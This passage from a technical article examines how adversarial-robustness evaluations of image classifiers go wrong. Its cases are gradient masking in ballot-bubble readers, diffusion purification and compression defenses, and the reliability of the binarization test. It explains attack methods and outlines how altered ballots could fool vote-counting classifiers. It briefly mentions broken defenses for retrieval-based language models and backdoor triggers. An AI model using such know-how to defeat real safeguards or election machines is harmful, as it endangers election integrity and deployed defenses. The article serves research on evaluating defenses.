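Fort also argues that some attacks within the correct limit mislead people as well as the model, which a distance check cannot detect. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two images altered by such attacks and gave the audience a short list of classes. Most people made the same mistake as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If many successful attacks are like this, robust accuracy at a fixed epsilon understates the model's robustness. But two images chosen by the defense's designer do not show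 how common such attacks are. Fort reports more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the model that combines all 54 layers. He calls the figure preliminary, and it is only an upper bound because it comes from his own attack.

### Ballot readers with zero gradients

Gradient masking can also appear in models that have no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The attacker prints ballots on which an empty bubble looks empty to a voter but counts as marked. The classifiers are standard designs that the researchers trained themselves, not any manufacturer's models.

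An attack on a ballot-reading machine can change an election result even with a modest success rate. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate trails by 2 points in a race that 12% of voters leave blank. If the altered bubbles fool the machine 10% of the time, and 30% of voters with a spoiled ballot submit it anyway, the trailing candidate wins. A model with 90% robust accuracy would therefore be unsafe, and overstating its robust accuracy could hide the danger.

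The researchers ran 20-step PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. As in defensive distillation, the computer had rounded the wrong class's tiny probability to zero, so the cross-entropy loss had no gradient. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, giving the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

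Another sign appeared in the APGD results at larger values of epsilon. The table gives robust accuracy for two networks trained on a harder dataset that includes ambiguous marks.

| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, difference of logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
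| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, difference of logits | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, both networks show two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Robust accuracy rises with epsilon, and the attack still fails on many images at an epsilon of 255/255, which allows any change to the image. Either sign would have been enough to reject the cross-entropy results. The remedy was to use only the numerator of AutoAttack's difference-of-logits ratio as the loss, because the full ratio does not work with two classes.

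For VGG-16, the warning sign was right that the attack could fail, but this had no practical effect on the results that mattered. The two losses give almost the same accuracy at every epsilon up to 64/255, far beyond the 8/255 at which Mahmood and colleagues consider the changes unnoticeable on a screen. For ResNet-20, the failure changed the conclusion, since the 30.4% accuracy at 8/255 was really 0%.

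The unavailable-gradients indicator would probably have caught the ResNet-20 problem before the attack started. On the harder dataset, 179 of the 1,000 clear bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, so a random sample of ten would include at least one 86% of the time. AutoAttack's warning covers the same failure. Evaluators may not think to run either check on an undefended model, and Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to report zero gradients in such a model.

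### Diffusion purification and its wrong gradients

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step. In diffusion-based purification, the defense adds noise to an incoming image, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. An attacker needs a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and has to deal with the defense's randomness.

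In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim noted that most designers treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack, and questioned the approximate gradients used to evaluate DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purification defense. They proposed an improved attack, but according to *ADBM* (2024), it still did not compute the full gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and found DiffPure less robust than its designers had claimed.

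Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the supposedly exact gradients as well:

- Evaluators averaged over too few random draws, so the gradients were noisy.
- A rounding difference in a widely used library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- The backward pass did not always reuse the same random noise, which matters for defenses whose denoising depends on it.
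- Some defenses steer the denoising with the original image, and the code ignored this second route from the image to the answer.
- One earlier attack, DiffHammer, implemented an approximation incorrectly.

Correcting these faults lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.11% to 48.05%, although the corrected attack took only 10 steps. Each image was still judged by a single purification.

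A single purification is a weak test of a randomized defense. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that it understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit an image. Kassis and colleagues adopted their stricter criterion, which counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications fails. Accuracy was 17.19% with AutoAttack, compared with 36.91% in the earlier work, which used PGD. When the model instead took a majority vote over the ten purifications, accuracy was 39.45%.

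The stricter count changes the threat model as well as the attack, so evaluators' mistakes do not explain all of the fall from 62% to 17%. This matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. Its reported robust accuracy of 92.67% fell to 2.73% when any of 128 purifications could fail. A model that randomly misclassified 1% of purifications would fail that test 72% of the time without any attack. The majority vote is fairer to the defense, but robust accuracy was still only 25.78%.

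Several existing checks apply to these faults. A finite-difference check along the computed gradient, with the noise held fixed, could reveal a missing route or mismatched time steps. Doubling the number of random draws would expose noisy gradients. In MimicDiffusion, code that ignores the steering leaves no connection between the input and the answer, so the gradient should be zero or missing. The unavailable-gradients indicator would then fire unless the evaluators had substituted an approximation. AutoAttack's warning about models that compute gradients during classification also applies.

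Comparing attacks would have given a weaker hint. Kassis and colleagues found that BPDA, a crude approximation, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 32.81% under the stricter count, while the earlier "exact" gradients reduced it only to 36.91%. A cruder method should not produce the stronger attack, but the gap is only about ten of the 256 test images.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. The attack constrains a measure of perceived similarity rather than the change to each pixel value, so this result does not contradict claims of robustness within the epsilon-ball.

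Designers of later defenses have begun to test against this attack. In *TARO* (2026), two standard purification defenses had 0.0% accuracy under it, while the new defense had substantially more. As an extra sanity check, *TARO* also tested the new defense on adversarial examples made against one of the standard defenses. If these transferred examples succeed more often than the direct attack, they can show that the direct attack is weak. Otherwise the check adds little, because the examples were not made to fool the new defense.

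### Compression that hides its gradients

Lossy compression discards small details of an image, so it might also discard an attacker's changes. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed several compression models in front of a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. Two of them, Hyperprior and CRDR, gave very different results at an epsilon of 4/255. Hyperprior is a neural compressor that aims for low distortion, while CRDR can also add plausible detail to make its output more realistic.

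| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| White-box PGD | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor | 0.98% | 47.62% |

White-box PGD had no effect on Hyperprior, while an attack that used no information about the compressor lowered accuracy by 30 points. Athalye and colleagues list this as their second warning sign. As a control that any evaluator can copy, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and ran PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 79.22%, compared with 78.92% with the real gradient, so the gradient carried almost no information.

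They also corrected their own earlier claim that repeated compression strengthens a defense. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round. That is close to the 5.50% for a defense with only one round. The warning sign here is that the less exact attack, which took less computation, beat the complete one.

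Räber and colleagues conclude that the robustness of realistic compression is not due to gradient masking. Part of their argument is that accuracy collapses at large epsilon, but an attack can succeed at large distances and still fail at small ones, as happened with the ensemble defense. Their loss plots are more informative. The loss around an image varied about equally for the high-realism and low-realism versions of CRDR, so realism did not make the loss surface rougher, though both versions were about six times as rough as the classifier alone.

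The attacks behind their main results stopped too early, however. They used 10 PGD steps by default, and in a separate run on 5,000 images, increasing this to 400 steps cut the accuracy of high-realism CRDR at 4/255 from 36.10% to 19.22%. Most of that drop came within the first 100 steps. The incomplete optimization indicator would have rejected the 10-step run automatically. Realism still helped after 400 steps, since the low-realism version kept only 7.68% accuracy, but part of that gap reflects its lower clean accuracy (46%, against 62% for the high-realism version).

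Räber and colleagues accept that the realistic model still masks its gradients to some degree. One sign is that when the defense repeats CRDR compression, attacks work better if they compute gradients through fewer rounds. Another is that the imitation network gave a stronger attack than the true gradient at 16/255, but this is weaker evidence because the attacks ran for different numbers of steps. The imitation network left 7.98% accuracy after 100 steps, while PGD with the true gradient left 13.93% after 10. With 100 steps, PGD left 2.54%, so the true gradient gave the stronger attack.

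Räber and colleagues did not run the binarization test. It would suit this defense because the compressor is deterministic and the classifier ends in an ordinary linear layer. The main risk is that compression, like coarse rounding, would force the evaluator to skip many images.

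## How much a pass or a fail should change one's confidence

How much the result of a check on an attack should change one's confidence depends on how often the check flags flawed evaluations and how often it flags sound ones. The best figures for both come from Zimmermann and colleagues, whose binarization test flagged 11 of 13 original evaluations and 4 of the 13 stronger attacks.

### What the error rates imply

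If the 13 original evaluations are representative of flawed evaluations, and the 13 stronger attacks of sound ones, the test catches 85% of flawed evaluations and wrongly flags 31% of sound ones. Both rates are imprecise because there are so few cases. Their 95% intervals are 58% to 96% and 13% to 58%, respectively.

Bayes' rule turns these rates into a change of confidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{flawed})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{sound})}.$$

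The last factor is the likelihood ratio. It is 11/4, or 2.75, for a fail and 2/9, or about 0.22, for a pass.

If 800 of 1,000 evaluations overstate robustness, about 677 of those 800 fail the test, as do about 62 of the 200 sound ones. A fail therefore raises the probability that an evaluation overstates robustness from 80% to about 92% (677 of 739), and a pass lowers it to about 47% (123 of 261).

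The 80% starting point is a judgment. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defenses for language models that look up documents, recounts three re-examinations that together found flaws in 30 of 32 earlier defenses, including all ten detection methods. But the researchers who broke these defenses mostly chose which ones to attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models, only about a quarter had reported robustness that was overstated by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows how much the starting point matters.

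| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 18% |
| 80% | 92% | 47% |
| 95% | 98% | 81% |

On these figures, a pass changes the odds by a factor of 4.5 and a fail by a factor of only 2.75. The test's designers intended the opposite, since they treat a fail as strong evidence and a pass as a minimum requirement. The result is reversed because the calculation counts the four alarms on stronger attacks as false.

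That is disputable, because at least one of the four flags was correct. FAB later beat the flagged attack on the defense of Mustafa and colleagues by more than 7 points. If all four were correct, the test would have caught 15 of 17 flawed evaluations and flagged none of 9 sound ones. A pass would then lower the probability that an evaluation is flawed from 80% to 32%. A fail would raise it to 100% if the false-alarm rate were truly zero, but nine sound cases are too few to rule out a rate of 30%, at which a fail would again raise it to about 92%.

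Some of the nine stronger attacks that passed may also be flawed. The corrected attack on the teacher-guided defense left at most 1% robust accuracy, so it can overstate robustness by at most one percentage point, but an attack that leaves 30% or 40% could overstate it by much more. Any flawed attack among the nine would be another that the tests failed to detect, which would make a pass weaker evidence that an attack is sound.

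### Why the rates may not carry over

Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defenses, and Pintor and colleagues also picked mostly defenses whose evaluations they knew to be incorrect. Those flaws were conspicuous enough for someone to find, so a test that catches them may do worse on flaws nobody has noticed, much as a medical test looks better when doctors try it only on patients with advanced disease.

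The selection also limits what the study can show about false alarms. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the study does not measure how often the test would wrongly flag a good attack on a truly robust model.

One of the six indicators fired on all five leaderboard models that have held up since. If those five evaluations are sound, the indicators flagged five of the nine sound evaluations in the study by Pintor and colleagues, along with all nine flawed ones. A flag would then raise an 80% prior probability that an evaluation is flawed to only 88%. Nine flawed evaluations with no misses are still compatible with a miss rate of up to 30%. At that rate, and with the same prior, an evaluation that triggers no indicator would still have a 73% chance of being flawed.

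The need for working code narrows the sample further. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break published defenses, began with about 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples. Its designers selected 211 clearly different defenses with public code and could reproduce 46 of them. Defenses that outsiders can run may well have more careful evaluations than the rest.

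All thirteen defenses classify CIFAR-10 images under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and the test could behave differently under another distance. Under $\ell_\infty$, planted corners are much noisier than random inner points, and the readout can use this to tell them apart. Under $\ell_2$, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so inner points drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 0.95 epsilon would almost all be only about 5% closer to the center than the planted point. That might make the test harder and cause more false alarms, but nobody has published error rates for this case.

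Zimmermann and colleagues also tuned the test's difficulty on the defenses whose results they report, and Pintor and colleagues set two of their thresholds the same way. Rates measured this way are usually better than rates on new cases.

Zimmermann and colleagues report no error bars because they consider their sample large enough for the results to be stable across runs. That is reasonable for a single score, since sampling error with 512 images is about two percentage points near the pass mark of 0.95. But the precision of the error rates depends on the number of defenses, and thirteen is a small sample.

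*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* provides a later case that was not part of that calibration. The original evaluation scored 60%, and the defense then lost most of its reported robustness. Including this case brings the number of flawed evaluations caught to 12 of 14, or 86%. However, the team already suspected the defense, so this case has the same selection problem.

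### From the modified model to the original

These error rates rest on the inference that if an attack fails on a model with a new last layer, its result on the original model cannot be trusted. The same re-evaluation of the ensemble defense states this strongly, saying that if the attack misses a planted example, "we know it must be too weak to be correct". Zimmermann and colleagues write more cautiously that such an attack will most likely overestimate robustness.

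The inference is reasonable because the two models share features that put the same obstacles in the attack's way, and because the planted solution guarantees that there is something to find. The scores also follow the strength of the attack. On twelve of the thirteen defenses, the stronger attack scored higher than the original one, and on the thirteenth the original already had a perfect score. If scores had nothing to do with strength, the stronger attack would score higher on all twelve by chance about once in 4,096 times.

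A failed attack is also weaker evidence of robustness when the attack's test score is low. Suppose the score equals the attack's chance of finding an adversarial example on the original model when one exists, and an image has a 50% chance of having one. If an attack with a score of 0.04 finds nothing, that chance falls only to 49%. With a score of 0.60 it falls to 29%, and with 0.95 to 5%. The original attack on the teacher-guided defense scored 0.04, so its failures were almost no evidence of robustness.

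The assumption is only roughly true, and two defenses show how far off it can be. The teacher-guided model classified about 91% of clean images correctly and 60% under the original attack, so the attack fooled it on about 30 images in 100. The corrected attack showed that about 90 in 100 had adversarial examples. The original attack therefore found about a third of them, but it solved only 4% of the planted tasks. For the ensemble defense, at least 78 images in 100 had adversarial examples and AutoAttack fooled the model on about 27, which is again about a third. The original attack solved 60% of the planted tasks for that defense.

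The planted task was therefore much harder than the real one for the first defense and easier for the second. The first comparison may make the test look worse than it is, because the unfrozen layers could have changed the planted points' labels, and the second uses only 100 images. Still, a test score does not reliably estimate how many adversarial examples an attack misses.

Because the test replaces the model's last layer, it can fail an attack that works or pass one that doesn't. Suppose a network has two features. One is the image's average brightness, which changes smoothly, and the original last layer uses only that. The other measures noise and is then rounded, so its gradient is zero. A planted corner moves pixel values up and down at random, which barely changes the average brightness, so the new last layer has to rely on the noise feature. A gradient-based attack would then fail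 every planted task although it works perfectly on the original model. If instead the original layer used the rounded feature and the new one used the smooth feature, the attack would pass the test but overstate the original model's robustness.

The difficulty setting can cause false alarms too. Suppose again that the readout adds up the pixel changes in the planted direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, the planted corner then scores 3,072, and the best of 1,000 inner points scores about 100. With the decision boundary at the study's setting of 0.999, an attack needs a score of about 3,069. Each pixel value at the wrong end of its range lowers the score by 2, so the attack can get one value wrong but not two. With the boundary halfway between those two scores, it could get more than 700 wrong.

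An attack with an exact gradient solves either version in one step. An attack with slightly noisy gradients could fail the harder version and still find many ordinary adversarial examples, because fooling the original model seldom requires getting nearly every pixel value right. Real networks must allow attacks more error than this simplified one does, since nine of the thirteen stronger attacks passed at 0.999.

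Despite these objections, if an attack misses adversarial examples on a closely related model, we still can't assume it would find them on the original. But this failure doesn't show that the reported robustness is much too high, because even a weak attack can give nearly the right figure when the model is truly robust on most images. A failed test is therefore a reason to improve the attack and measure again, and it should not count as a break of the defense.

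### Tuning a test until the attack passes

Relaxing the test until the attack does almost perfectly, as Zimmermann and colleagues recommend, keeps sound attacks from failing because the test is too hard. But it also lets the designers of a defense try many settings and publish the one that passed.

Reporting only the best of several settings makes a pass weaker evidence, as a rough calculation shows. On the study's figures, a flawed evaluation has a 15% chance of passing one test, and a sound one has a 69% chance. If an evaluator reports the best of five settings, and the results are independent, those chances rise to 57% and almost 100%. A pass then lowers the probability of a flaw from 80% to only 69%, instead of to 47%. Results at neighbouring settings are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction.

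If an attack fails the test and the evaluator fixes a bug or adds steps until the attack passes, the test has served its purpose, provided the evaluator then reruns the improved attack on the original model and reports the new figure. The change is a problem when it helps only on the test. For example, if the readout separates points mainly by noise, an attack that starts at a random corner of the ball may solve the planted task before it takes a step, but that starting point may not help against the original model.

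Comparing the score with that of random sampling guards against part of this. As a second control, an evaluator can run a deliberately weakened version of the attack, such as PGD with two steps or with its gradient replaced by random numbers. If the weakened attack also passes, the setting is too easy. Choosing the settings before running the attack, or letting someone outside the team choose them, also helps.

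### Treating a pass as proof

Zimmermann and colleagues call passing the test a necessary condition for an adequate attack, meaning that a good attack should pass but a bad one might too. On their project page, they make the stronger claim that passing gives "compelling evidence" that the attack has enough power. Their own rates support a weaker claim, because if an evaluation was likely to be flawed before the test, a pass leaves roughly even odds that it is flawed.

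Papers also commonly treat simpler checks as sufficient when they are only necessary, and nobody has measured the error rates of these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint* (2024) proposes a defense and concludes that it "passes these sanity checks". Its evidence includes higher accuracy under FGSM than under PGD, higher accuracy under black-box attacks than under white-box ones, and a nonzero input gradient. For example, a defended ResNet-50 kept 61.82% accuracy under the white-box attack and 70.33% under the black-box attack.

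A moderately weak attack would produce the same order of figures. A non-zero gradient rules out only the crudest failure. The k-winners-take-all network also had non-zero gradients, yet it lost most of its reported robustness under a repaired attack. Guesmi and Shafique measured gradients "to rule out gradient obfuscation", another name for gradient masking. They found gradient lengths between 0.44 and 5.72 for the middle 90% of images, so the gradients neither vanished nor exploded. That rules out two causes of masking but not others, such as the randomness of their own filters.

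How much a pass should change one's confidence depends on how many flawed evaluations would also pass. Suppose that an evaluation has an 80% prior probability of being flawed, and that every sound evaluation passes a simple check. If half of the flawed ones also pass, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw to 67%. If 95% of them pass, it lowers the probability only to 79%. The case of Parametric Noise Injection suggests that some flawed evaluations do pass, but not how many.

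### How many papers run the checks

There appears to be no published count of how many defense papers run the five-sign comparison, the six indicators or the binarization test, so the available evidence is indirect. Popovic and colleagues listed eight works that used the five signs as a checklist, and several later defense papers also use them this way, so that check is at least familiar. Pintor and colleagues write that researchers have "mostly neglected" the broader 2019 guidelines because they are hard to apply.

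The binarization test seems to be less common. The official code from Zimmermann and colleagues had 18 GitHub stars and 3 forks in April 2025, nearly three years after its release, while the attack library CleverHans had about 5,600 stars in 2022. The gap is large, though stars measure interest more than use, and a library serves many more purposes than a single test. The re-evaluation of the ensemble defense used the binarization test, but two of the researchers involved had helped design the test.

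A neighbouring field, defenses against backdoor attacks, has a better survey. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger in the input makes the model misbehave. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on such defenses and found that they almost never test a defense against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows how the defense works. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 80% released their code. Abad, Krček and colleagues recorded whether each paper tested an adaptive attacker, but not whether it checked the attack itself.

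These results do not transfer directly because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all adversarial-example defenses had some adaptive evaluation by 2020. They still show that such a count is feasible. The 211 defenses collected for *AutoAdvExBench* would be a convenient sample. A useful count would record which check each paper ran, at what settings, and whether it reported any failed attempts, since a published pass may be the last of several tries.
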